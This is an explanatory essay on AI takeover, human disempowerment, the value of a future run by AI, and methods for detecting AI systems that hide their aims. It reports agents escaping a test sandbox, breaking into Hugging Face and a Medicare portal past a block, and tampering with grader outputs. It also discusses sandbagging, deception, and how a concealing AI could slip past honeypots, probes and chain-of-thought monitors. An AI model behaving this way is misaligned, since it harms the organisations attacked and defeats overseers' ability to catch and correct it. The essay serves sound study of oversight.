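Growing from one kilogram to the mass of all the stars in 4 billion galaxies takes about 170 doublings. If a kind group spends 10% of its income on kindness over that period, a selfish group that spends nothing on it ends up about 130,000 times larger. If the kind group spends only a billionth, the selfish group ends up larger by about one part in ten million. So if the low estimates of what kindness requires are right, competition over growth alone would never eliminate the kind group.

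But the billionth that AI systems would give up to spare people is a share of everything they might eventually own. At the start, most of their industry may be on Earth, and a group that left the farmland and oceans alone could be giving up a large part of what was available. Greenblatt lists an industrial race between AI systems that can't coordinate as one case in which a small motive to spare people would not be enough. A selfish group could also take Earth without first outgrowing the kind one, if nobody was able to stop it.

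AI 2027 avoids much of this because one company dominates in America, and the American and Chinese systems make a deal. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) instead gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind it, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026.

Nesov has two answers to the argument from competition. He expects capable AI systems to be able to coordinate and to prevent unwanted changes in their descendants' values, so even a slight concern for people could last indefinitely. He also thinks the first AI systems to match humans may fear building something much smarter whose aims they can't control. They might halt such work for decades, giving them time to pass on their own values, including any concern for people they picked up from human writing. One reader finds this unlikely and expects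 any such AI to want to speed the work up.

Raemon agrees that coordination would solve the problem if it happened while the AI systems that care about people were still strong enough to impose an agreement on the others. A reader of his post adds that if a region of space can be defended against any attacker, people who fall behind would lose the cosmic endowment but needn't go extinct. They would still need a defender, because they could hardly hold off a superintelligence themselves.

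### What would keep the calm going?

An AI could care about humanity and still kill everyone alive today. Nesov mostly argues that humanity's future would survive, and he concedes that a superintelligence willing to use very few resources on humans might restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. The brain scans at the end of AI 2027 would fit this kind of concern. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people only as computer simulations might take about a trillionth of an AI's resources, while preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth. Keeping people in shelters while industry destroyed the rest of the planet would take an amount between the two.

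People would almost certainly notice the option that requires the least sacrifice from an AI, and they would object to living in a shelter while the oceans boiled. Daily life would continue as before only if the AI cared about people as they live now, and cared enough to choose whichever of the three options requires the most sacrifice.

The AI must also be willing to wait. One that badly wanted results this year might consider a month's delay a serious loss, however many galaxies it could have later. People's chances also depend on where the AI builds. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for reaching other galaxies starts on Mercury, so an AI that followed it would have little need for Earth once it was established on Mercury. Consensus-1 fills up Earth first, where people are in the way.

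Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of all living people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction, though he calls the topic very speculative. Some of those deaths would come from the fight for control, which an AI could avoid by taking power quietly. Most of his extinction estimate comes from industrial expansion, which he gives a 15% chance of killing everyone. A hidden takeover would not remove this danger and could only delay it until factories spread to where people live.

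An unnoticed loss that an AI planned may be safer for people's lives than one nobody planned, provided that the hidden AI cares about people at all. Once one system or a close alliance has won, it can be patient, and nobody can punish it for being kind. If control slips away to thousands of competing systems, people's food and land could go to more profitable uses even if none of those systems wants people dead. Kulveit and colleagues think that gradual disempowerment could end in extinction for this kind of reason.

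To protect people from such competition for millions of years, a ruling AI would need stable goals and no serious rivals, like any other institution that locks in its power. This arrangement is the most likely to keep people alive, but it would also make their loss of control permanent.

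## How bad is the loss if people live well?

A patient AI could keep Earth safe for millions of years, and people there might live better than anyone does now. In that case, how bad the outcome is depends on how much the rest of the cosmic endowment was worth, and to whom.

### Ten trillion lives a second

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many people the stars could support. It considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which is a small part of what a civilisation could reach. Bostrom counts roughly 10^13 stars there. He assumes that future engineers could use each star to power 10^42 computer operations per second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10^17. The number of minds that could exist at once is then

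10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38

If each mind lives for a century, 10^38 lives are lost for every century of delay in settling the supercluster, or about 10^29 per second. For readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person, Bostrom gives a more cautious estimate, which assumes 10 billion biological humans around an average star. That makes 10^23 people at a time, and more than ten trillion lives lost for every second of delay.

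He assumes that these lives would be worth living, that a happy life counts just as much when many others exist, and that future lives matter as much as present ones. His conclusion still holds if we relax these assumptions somewhat. Someone who values variety, and so thinks each extra life adds a little less, can still accept it if a significant part of what they value keeps growing with the number of lives.

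The "waste" in Bostrom's title is the loss caused by delay. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, writers now mostly use the phrase for the larger loss from never expanding, or from expanding badly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom reckons that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. For a utilitarian, who judges outcomes by total well-being, a happy Earth would make up for almost none of the loss from never settling space, because ten billion people on one planet are one ten-trillionth of the 10^23 people in Bostrom's cautious estimate.

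### A billionth or a half

Suppose people would otherwise have had the whole endowment, which is about 4 billion galaxies on Armstrong and Sandberg's highest estimate. A billionth of that is four galaxies, or roughly 400 billion stars. Let *r* be the share that people keep, and assume for now that whatever the AI does with the rest is worth nothing. If value is proportional to resources, then V = *r*. If it levels off, one simple formula is

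V = *r* / (*r* + *k*)

where *k* is the share at which value reaches half its maximum. The table gives each outcome as a percentage of the best possible.

| Outcome | Value proportional to resources | Value levels off early (*k* = one ten-billionth) | Value levels off late (*k* = one millionth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Survival with a billionth | 0.0000001% | 91% | 0.1% |
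| Survival with half | 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If value is proportional, keeping four galaxies is almost as bad as extinction. Going from a billionth to a half adds about 500 million times as much value as going from extinction to a billionth. If value levels off early, surviving with a billionth loses only 9% of the possible value. By Greaves's test, with its 90% threshold, surviving with a billionth is an existential catastrophe in the first and third columns but not in the second.

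An AI that left people only Earth would leave them far less than a billionth of the endowment. Measured by sunlight, Earth's share is around 10^−30, which is worth practically nothing in any of the three columns. For a happy Earth to achieve 91% of the possible value, the curve would have to level off at the scale of a single planet. A second, equally happy planet would then add only about four percentage points. Some people may accept that, but it is a stronger claim than saying that nobody needs 4 billion galaxies.

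The proportional view also has strange implications. It implies that getting four galaxies for certain is no better than a gamble with a one-in-500-million chance of getting half the endowment and extinction otherwise. Someone could accept this as a ranking of outcomes and still think it wrong to gamble with other people's lives.

In an essay written with Fin Moorhouse for his series *Better Futures* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill argues that most views on which value levels off are more demanding than they look. If the value of the whole universe levels off, and there are countless civilisations too far away for us to see, then humanity's contribution is a tiny step along the curve. A short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight, so in practice the value humanity adds is still proportional to the amount of good it creates.

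To avoid this, we could say that only the value of the difference humanity makes levels off. But if good and bad things level off separately, and one happy solar system is enough to get halfway to the maximum, then one equally bad solar system is enough to lose half the possible value, even for a civilisation spread over 10^22 stars. Subtracting the bad from the good first, so that only the net value levels off, gives a less demanding view. But then, when good and bad almost balance across millions of galaxies, one extra happy solar system can turn a future no better than extinction into one of the best.

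### If only actual people count

Philosophers call a view person-affecting if it counts only what happens to people who exist or will exist anyway. On such a view, the 10^23 people who might have lived around other stars are not victims, because they never exist. So if everyone on Earth is healthy and rich, it is hard to say who has lost anything.

Even later generations may have no complaint. Large events change who meets whom and when people have children, and so change who is born. In the invented timeline, most people alive in 2130 would never have existed if auditors had caught the AI systems in 2039, so they can't say that the loss made them worse off.

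Bostrom replies that people alive now might live long enough to enjoy the endowment. He argues that technology forecasts have such a poor record that putting the chance below about 1% would be overconfident. If success would give each person a billion more years of experience, a 1% chance of it is worth 10 million years on average, compared with the roughly 40 years that sudden extinction would take from each of us. People who hold this view would also have reason to want technology to advance quickly, because anyone who dies of old age first would miss out on those extra years.

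This reply is more convincing about extinction than about a comfortable loss. An AI that wanted people to live well could cure ageing, and four galaxies divided among 8 billion people would give each of them 50 stars. They would lose out badly only if a person could keep benefiting from more resources almost without limit. Bostrom is unsure about this, since Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money, but he thinks that technology might turn extra resources into greater mental powers and longer lives. On a person-affecting view, then, an unnoticed loss could be fairly mild if people kept a few galaxies and could rely on keeping them.

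### Comfort without self-government

People may think that it matters who decides, even when the decisions are good. *Better Futures* suggests a way to express this: the value of a future might be the *product* of factors such as happiness, diversity and autonomy, rather than their sum. In one example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. If the low score is for autonomy, raising all the others to a perfect 1 would bring the product to 0.03, so no amount of comfort could make up for the lack of autonomy.

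This argument works only because the factors multiply. Someone who adds them instead will think that a happy society without autonomy has most of what matters. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano gave a less mathematical argument. He values the process by which people work out what they want and how to live together, and he worries that AI could send it in a bad direction. People would then be happy with where they ended up because their wishes had changed along the way. Their contentment would be poor evidence that things had gone well. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly warn that people might engineer their own preferences, and their children's, to be satisfied with very little of what was possible.

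The best reply is that people on a comfortable Earth could still govern themselves. They could vote on schools, taxes and borders, and their governments could carry out the results. Today's democracies don't govern the Andromeda galaxy, and nobody thinks this makes them less free.

However, Andromeda is only out of our reach for now, whereas these citizens would have permanently lost any chance of a say in it. They might also have less control over Earth than they seem to. If an AI lets them decide about schools only because it has no interest in schools, they are like tenants whose landlord could evict them at any time but never does. Some people would consider that a serious loss of freedom even if the AI never interfered, while others would happily accept it.

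### Most people never had much influence

Some people who expect gradual disempowerment and agree it would be bad for humanity as a whole doubt that most individuals would mind. An ordinary worker already has no control over the economy. If she quits, someone similar takes her job. She can lose her house in a recession without ever learning why. Her vote almost never decides an election. She had no say in whether smartphones were invented, and her grandchildren will probably reject many of her values.

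A person with no say over humanity's long-run future may still be reasonably happy, because she cares about her family, friends and hobbies. Very few people want to control distant galaxies. If a remote bureaucracy already ignores her, she may not care whether people or machines run it, and machines might do a better job. Even the descendants of landowners who lost power to entrepreneurs would probably not go back to a world with smallpox and no electricity.

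This is a good reason to doubt that people would *feel* the loss. But influence that is negligible for each person can be decisive for all of them together. If a city's million voters all lost the vote, the mayor would be free to ignore them, even though taking away any one person's vote would change nothing. The same goes for workers who could strike and soldiers who could refuse an order. An ordinary worker's comfortable life depends partly on power she shares with millions of others, even if she never uses it.

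People who make this argument admit that a single dominant AI with the wrong aims might give humans nothing. They are more hopeful about a world of many AI systems, where an AI might show the others that it is trustworthy by looking after humans. But competition between those systems could also displace people.

The argument also leaves out the value of the stars themselves. Losing them can matter even if people don't want to own them, just as the burning of a forest can matter to more than its would-be owners.

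### Would the AIs' future be worth anything?

So far, we have assumed that the AI's share of the endowment has no value. That may be a mistake, since billions of galaxies run by AI could contain enormous numbers of minds. If those minds lived well, humanity's loss of control might not make the universe much worse.

In a 2018 post, Christiano asked which AIs would be good successors to humanity even if their aims were not the ones we intended. He thought at the time that this might be the most important question in moral philosophy. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes his description of a common intuition "that we should be happy for our AI descendants, whatever they choose to do". Christiano rejects this as a general rule but thinks some AIs would be good successors.

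Christiano gives a deliberately implausible example. Developers simulate Earth and let evolution run until it produces an intelligent species with its own civilisation. Just before that civilisation becomes as advanced as ours, they show it the real world and hand over control. Christiano appeals to the golden rule, because we would want the same treatment if we were in the simulation. These successors would have their own aims, but they might well have friendships, curiosity and art.

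Critics can answer that we like these successors only because evolution has probably given them values close to ours. If so, the example shows that an AI doesn't have to obey us to be a good successor, but we can learn little from it about AI that companies train to be useful.

"Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs" argues that people rate such futures too low because they picture a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Part of the evidence that this image influences people's judgements is an informal Twitter poll. Even if the image does explain people's low ratings, those ratings could still be correct.

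In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare future AIs to Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Feeling pleasure and pain would not have made Deep Blue play better, and they guess that a superintelligence could likewise run the universe without any feelings. They think the main reason to expect joy in the far future would be that somebody there wants it to exist. They also think an AI that cared only about pleasure could ruin the future by filling the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain able to feel it. Someone who believes that only pleasure matters would call that outcome close to perfect.

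The AI's share could also be worth less than nothing. Pain seems to have evolved because it is an effective way to control behaviour. An AI indifferent to suffering might, for the same reason, build worker minds that feel pain.

In the interview with Filan, Christiano guessed that misalignment makes the future 10–20% worse in expectation, counting the chance that it never happens. If developers failed completely, he thought the loss would be close to 100%, though the outcome would probably not be quite as bad as a barren Earth.

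If humans died out, however, another civilisation might still settle the stars. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation if most other mammals survived. He also gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. If both chances are 50% and independent, there is a 75% chance that someone would settle it. An AI that took control of the stars would plausibly keep everyone else out. If the AI's civilisation had no value and the others would have had some, losing the stars to AI while people live well could be worse overall than a plague that killed every human.

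### How well would people have used the stars?

Keeping humans in charge would not guarantee a good future for AI systems. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AI systems that matter morally, it will be extremely hard to keep control of them without mistreating them. A human civilisation might own trillions of such minds and treat them as ordinary software. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, question whether AI should be aligned with human preferences, since some humans are sadists.

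People might make other mistakes that are just as hard for them to see. *Better Futures* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people, with no war and an unspoiled Earth. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even this could fall far short of the best future, because it might be too small or its people might misunderstand what makes a life go well. Suppose its citizens try to be fair by giving AI minds full voting rights, and the minds multiply until they outvote everyone else. The citizens may have lost nearly everything if human values are especially important, but if they aren't, refusing those minds the vote could be a terrible injustice.

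People might also spend the endowment on themselves. The world's billionaires own around $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that they give away roughly $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. This is only weak evidence about people who might be billions of times richer, but it gives little reason to expect great wealth to make them generous.

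MacAskill puts the chance that humanity survives this century above 80%, counting permanent disempowerment as a failure to survive even if nobody dies. But he expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10% of the best possible value. Using 80% and 10%, removing every threat to survival would add 2% of the best possible value (20% × 10%). Making sure that a surviving civilisation did as well as possible would add 72% (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much. These are rough personal estimates, and MacAskill accepts that improving the future may be much harder than ensuring survival.

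If he is right, an unnoticed loss is less bad than the number of lost galaxies suggests, because people would probably have wasted most of them. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 for extinction to 100 for the best possible future, a human future is worth 10 and the AI's civilisation is worth 2. The loss is 8 points, or 80% of what people could expect. That falls short of Greaves's 90% threshold for an existential catastrophe but exceeds the 50% threshold that she also considers reasonable. At the 90% threshold, the verdict could depend on whether the AI's civilisation is worth 2 points or half a point, and nobody knows how to estimate that.

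Someone who can't decide between these moral views could average them. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, common-sense utopia, a happy society on a small scale, is worth 0.01% of the best possible future on a view with no upper limit on value, and 80% on each of two views where value levels off. If all three views get equal weight, its average value is about 53% of the best possible future.

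This average assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is equally large on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that is implausible. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe we can affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have made the view without a limit less than a billionth as important as before in decisions about a fixed number of people, which seems absurd. If the difference is instead ten times as large on that view as on each of the others, the value of common-sense utopia falls from 53% to 13%. A future in which an AI keeps people comfortable, but with less freedom than they would have in that utopia, would presumably be worth less.

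## What could reveal an AI that is hiding its aims?

The auditors in the invented timeline had five years to discover that the AI systems' aims differed from their charter, and they never did.

Auditors today have four main ways to look for hidden aims. They can practise on AI systems in which researchers have planted an aim, measure what goes on inside an AI, read the reasoning it writes down, and check whether it behaves differently when it seems unobserved. These methods have exposed some hidden behaviour in experiments, but an AI could pass every check and still be hiding something.

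### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use a story about an AI that guards a diamond to explain the basic difficulty. The AI controls a vault full of doors and traps, and is very good at predicting what the cameras will show after any series of actions. People can't follow the actions themselves, so they watch the predicted video and approve a plan if the diamond is still there at the end.

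Some of these plans stop the robber. In others, the robber takes the diamond and someone tampers with the cameras so that they still show the diamond in place. To predict the video correctly, the AI has to take the tampering into account, so it has information about what really happened. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge and want to know how to train an AI to report it.

An obvious approach is to add a second component, a "reporter", that answers questions using the AI's internal state. People stage thousands of cases in which they know what happened, ask the reporter whether the diamond is still there, and reward correct answers. But a reporter could get a perfect score either by reporting what the AI knows or by working out what a person watching the video would believe.

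| What happens | What the video shows | Reporter that says what the AI knows | Reporter that says what people would believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robber fails | Diamond | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| The robber takes the diamond | Empty stand | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| The robber takes it and someone tampers with the cameras | Diamond | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

The reporters disagree only in the last row. If people don't know about the tampering, they will mark "It's there" as correct and so reward the wrong reporter. They can stage camera tricks and add them to the training, but only tricks they have thought of.

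The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit where Christiano and Xu did this work, later offered prizes for solutions. *Prizes for ELK proposals* called the problem "unsolved in the worst case". For every training method the researchers had thought of, they could describe a case in which the AI would knowingly give a plainly wrong answer. This standard is demanding because one imaginable failure is enough to reject a method, and the researchers acknowledged that such cases might never occur in practice.

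The AI systems in the timeline present the same problem. A system that had learned to say whatever people would believe could be wrong about the stars without anyone being able to tell, even if everything it said about Earth checked out.

### Looking for planted aims

Auditors can't measure how well they find hidden aims unless someone already knows what those aims are, so researchers plant an aim in an AI and ask other people to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained an AI to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams who didn't know what the objective was. Three teams found the objective. This showed that such audits can work, but the researchers tested only one AI.

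For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 AI models for auditors to practise on. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. The researchers also trained the models not to confess when asked. Another AI, acting as the auditor, questions a model and makes ten guesses about what it is hiding. The auditor succeeds if any guess is right. The researchers ran this test 16 times for each model with each set of tools.

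The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. In that tool, a helper AI wrote many different openings, and the model continued them as raw text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that examined the models' internal workings helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best tools that worked from outside. Sometimes the auditor had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger one might do better.

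The results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. Nobody knows which group would be more like an AI that developed hidden aims on its own.

Many of the planted behaviours are also easier to find than a long-term aim would be. An AI with a planted habit of flattery shows it in ordinary conversations, but an auditor could talk for months to an AI whose aim concerns distant galaxies without seeing any sign of that aim.

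All 56 models in AuditBench were hiding a behaviour, and even with the best tool, the auditor missed it 42% of the time. An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that an AI is hiding nothing. AuditBench can't show how often auditors would report hidden behaviour in a model that has none, because it included no such models.

### Reading an AI's internal signals

As an AI processes text, it produces huge numbers of internal values called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a small program that reads these values and estimates whether the AI is lying. The probe doesn't need the AI's cooperation, and running it takes far less computing power than having another powerful AI read everything.

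Researchers can easily tell an AI to lie and record what happens inside it, but they care more about lies it tells on its own. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues addressed this in 2025 by training probes on AI systems that were following instructions to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes in scenarios where an AI deceived people without being told to, such as one involving insider trading.

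*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to testing for hidden aims. The researchers trained probes on about 163,000 conversations, some of which contained statements that the AI had reason to know were false. They then tested the probes on two AI models that denied having a particular hidden goal, one lying and the other telling the truth. They removed the models' written reasoning, so nobody could have told the two apart by reading what they said.

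The probe ranked a lie above an honest denial 99.5% of the time. With a fixed alarm threshold, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. This is encouraging because a probe that had only learned what people would believe would have given both models the same score, since their words were the same. But researchers had planted this goal too, and a goal that arose by itself might look different inside an AI.

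A false alarm rate of 3% may also be too high for everyday use. Suppose an AI gives a million answers and 1,000 of them are lies. The probe would catch 940 lies and flag almost 30,000 honest answers, so only about 3% of its alarms would be real. Engineers can reduce false alarms by making a probe less sensitive, but then it misses more lies. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements ranked cases correctly about 98% of the time, but it caught 57% of the deceptive runs at a false alarm rate of 2%, and only 19% at a rate of 1%.

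It isn't always clear what a probe has learned to recognise, either. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that its probes detected whether someone had instructed the AI to deceive, rather than whether it did. Such a probe could be useful against people who misuse an AI, but it might miss an AI that deceives without being told to.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to detect only statements that an AI believes to be false. Their probes don't look for true statements that mislead people, or for intentions the AI never mentions. For example, an AI could accurately describe a spacecraft's engines and fuel but leave out what the spacecraft would do when it arrived.

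Auditors can partly get around this by asking directly. In some of their tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They wrote both answers for the AI, "Yes" and "No", and compared the probe's readings. An AI can't avoid this test by staying silent. If the probe worked on that AI, a clean result would be good evidence that the AI didn't believe "No" was a lie. But auditors still have to think of the right question.

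### Reading what an AI writes to itself

Many AI systems work through a problem in writing before they answer. Researchers call this a chain of thought, and developers use other AI systems to monitor it for signs of misbehavior. A monitor might detect an AI's plan to cheat on a test before the AI carries it out.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for monitoring an AI's written reasoning to work. The AI must need to write down its reasoning to solve hard problems. People must be able to read what it writes, and the writing must match the process that produced the answer. The monitor must recognise a harmful plan. Finally, reading the reasoning must reveal more than watching the AI's actions would.

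Researchers can test some of these conditions. To see whether the reasoning is truthful, they can slip a hint into a maths problem, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is 42. If the hint changes the AI's answer but never appears in its reasoning, the reasoning has left out something important. To measure what monitors gain from the reasoning, researchers can stage 100 acts of sabotage. If monitors catch 60 by watching actions alone and 85 when they can also read the reasoning, then access to the reasoning is worth 25 catches. (These figures are invented.)

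Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026. They looked for one measure for each of the five conditions, such as a readability score from 0 to 4. Every measure appeared in at least one company's reports, but no company had reported all five. The companies mostly ran their own tests in their own ways, so outsiders can't easily check or compare the results. All three have also reported that monitoring their newest models in this way is becoming harder, and OpenAI described "a substantial decrease" for GPT-6 Astra.

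If a monitor finds nothing wrong in an AI's written reasoning, that shows the AI didn't write down anything the monitor recognised as a harmful plan. This is most reassuring about plans too complicated for the AI to make without writing, such as taking over a company's computer network, which would probably involve working out many steps. But an AI that grades its possible successors could favour the ones most like itself without any plan. It would only need a slight preference each time, which might never appear in its written reasoning.

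### When nobody seems to be watching

If an AI behaves well only when it thinks people are watching, researchers might catch it with a "honeypot", a fake situation in which it seems to have a chance to misbehave unobserved. They compare what it does there with what it does in an obvious test.

A honeypot works only if the AI can't tell it from a real opportunity. Even then, an AI that would misbehave in one out of every 10,000 opportunities has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 honeypots undetected. Researchers can fake a small prize, such as an unlocked file, but an AI that is waiting for a chance to take over permanently has no reason to risk everything for one, and a chance to control the world is very hard to fake. Yudkowsky's argument about concealment also applies, since an AI that knows it might get caught may not try.

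*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested a related hidden behaviour called sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability. One team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, prepared five AI models. Two did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the team had given them odd behaviours to confuse the investigators.

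A second team spent up to 160 working hours trying to find the sandbaggers. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three models that were not sandbagging. The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, and classified two of the five correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

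Training a model on a single correct answer to a test question did work well, restoring the full performance of both sandbagging models. But it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Developers could still use this training to remove sandbagging without knowing which models were doing it. They would need a correct answer to train on, however, and they have none for questions about what an AI will do with power it doesn't have yet.

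The researchers trained these models directly to sandbag, so the models weren't doing it to achieve some goal of their own. The investigators' poor results are therefore only indirect evidence about an AI that decides for itself when to behave well.

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company's computers during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI reported that adding the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make agents over 100 times less likely to break into computer systems in that test. The difference may have nothing to do with whether the agents thought anyone was watching. But it means that even when an AI isn't hiding anything, its good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

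### What one clean audit is worth

Suppose the owners of an AI think there is a 10% chance that it is hiding its aims. They order an audit that comes back clean for 95% of honest AI systems and 80% of concealing ones. If the audit is clean, the chance that the AI is hiding something is

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 8.6%

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 AI systems are hiding their aims. The audit clears 80 of those and 855 of the 900 honest ones. Of the 935 systems with clean reports, 80 are hiding their aims, so a clean report only lowers the chance that a system is doing so from 10% to about 8.6%.

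They would learn more from a bad result. The audit raises an alarm about 20 concealing systems and 45 honest ones, so the chance of concealment after an alarm is about 31%. That is three times as high as before, but the AI is still more likely to be honest. A 31% chance is far too high to ignore if a mistake would be irreversible. A company with a close rival may ignore it anyway, as the committee in AI 2027 does with the evidence against Agent-4.

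If the audit caught 58% of concealing systems, as the best tool in AuditBench did, a clean result would lower the estimate to 4.7%. To lower it to 1%, the audit would have to catch about 91%.

The owners could also repeat the audit. If each result were independent, ten clean audits would lower the chance of concealment to about 2%, but about 40% of honest systems would fail at least one of the ten, creating many false alarms to investigate. The results probably wouldn't be independent, though, because an AI that can evade an audit once can probably evade the same audit again. If the same systems passed and failed every time, ten clean audits would leave the estimate at 8.6%. The owners would do better to combine methods with different weaknesses, for example by using a probe on an AI whose written reasoning looks clean.

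All these calculations assume that the owners know how often a concealing AI would pass, but in practice they have to guess this from experiments with planted aims.

### How long did people take to notice in 2026?

In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers at least twice without anyone intending it. The incidents show how long people can take to notice what AI systems are doing, although these agents weren't pursuing secret long-term aims.

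In the first incident to become public, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work in an isolated environment, but they got out, reached the internet, and between July 11 and 13 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face noticed first and announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

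On July 19, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alarm about something else the agents were doing. While investigating it, OpenAI's staff found login credentials for Hugging Face and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. This was how OpenAI found out, on July 20, nine days after the break-in began, that it was responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

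OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. Around May 26, one of its teams saw an agent using a shared software service as a message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On June 27, another alarm led investigators to the same cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents overloaded the shared service until it failed. OpenAI found that the agents had taken control of the service. It fixed several weaknesses and restarted the tests two days later. Its incident-response leaders didn't yet understand that the agents were working together.

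The second incident took even longer to come to light. On June 18, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into part of an Australian government website with statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the site had blocked the agent from getting some information, and the agent found a way around the block. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

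Nobody in the Australian government noticed the break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of old agent runs. OpenAI emailed the government on September 10, using an address for security tips from the public, and a government team read the message the next day. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's investigation would also cover why the government's own systems had missed the break-in.

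| | Hugging Face | Medicare website |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | July 11–13 | June 18 |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| When OpenAI knew its agents were involved | July 20 | By August 12 |
| When OpenAI told the victim | July 20 | September 10 |
| Time from break-in to telling the victim | 9 days | 12 weeks |

Neither case is good evidence of a long-term hidden aim. The Medicare agent was looking for statistics that someone had asked it to find. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to succeed at a test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. A Hugging Face employee who investigated the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

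Some of the agents tried to hide their cheating by tampering with their own outputs so that the automated grader would accept their solutions as honest. But OpenAI says the agents wrote about this openly in their reasoning, and that it found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers. An AI with a secret plan for the next century would have had good reason not to attract attention by crashing a shared service and attacking a well-known company.

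Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people see the incident. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also studied the agents' behaviour. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. They would have had to examine the earlier training to learn how the behaviour developed.

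The delays don't mean that the agents were good at hiding. OpenAI says its usual safeguards, which weren't running during these tests, would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. People also saw several warning signs but didn't understand how serious they were. Better probes wouldn't have helped much with that misjudgment, but OpenAI could have avoided some of the delay by monitoring its tests as closely as its products and by assigning someone to review the alarms together.

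OpenAI also used its records to find the Medicare break-in weeks later, though nobody had complained. An AI hiding its aims would therefore have to escape detection by future investigators with better tools, as well as by the people watching it now. Developers thus have a good reason to keep complete records where their AI systems can't change them.

But finding out later helps only if people can still act. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's network to having administrator access across several parts. OpenAI took nine days to find out that the agents were involved, but it could still shut them down. Nine days would have been far too late for the company in the earlier example, which lost control of its AI within four hours.

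## What could reveal a society losing control of its future?

If a society lost control of its future because companies and governments kept choosing whichever system worked better, investigators would have to notice the change in ordinary records, such as national accounts, laws and electricity bills. There would be no break-in or lie for them to discover. Many of the figures that governments watch most closely would probably be improving.

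### Richer every year

Suppose people direct 90% of the world's resources and AI systems direct the other 10%. Whoever directs a resource decides what it is used for, even if somebody else owns it. The part that people direct grows by 4% a year, and the AI part grows by 25%. The two parts are equal after *t* years, where

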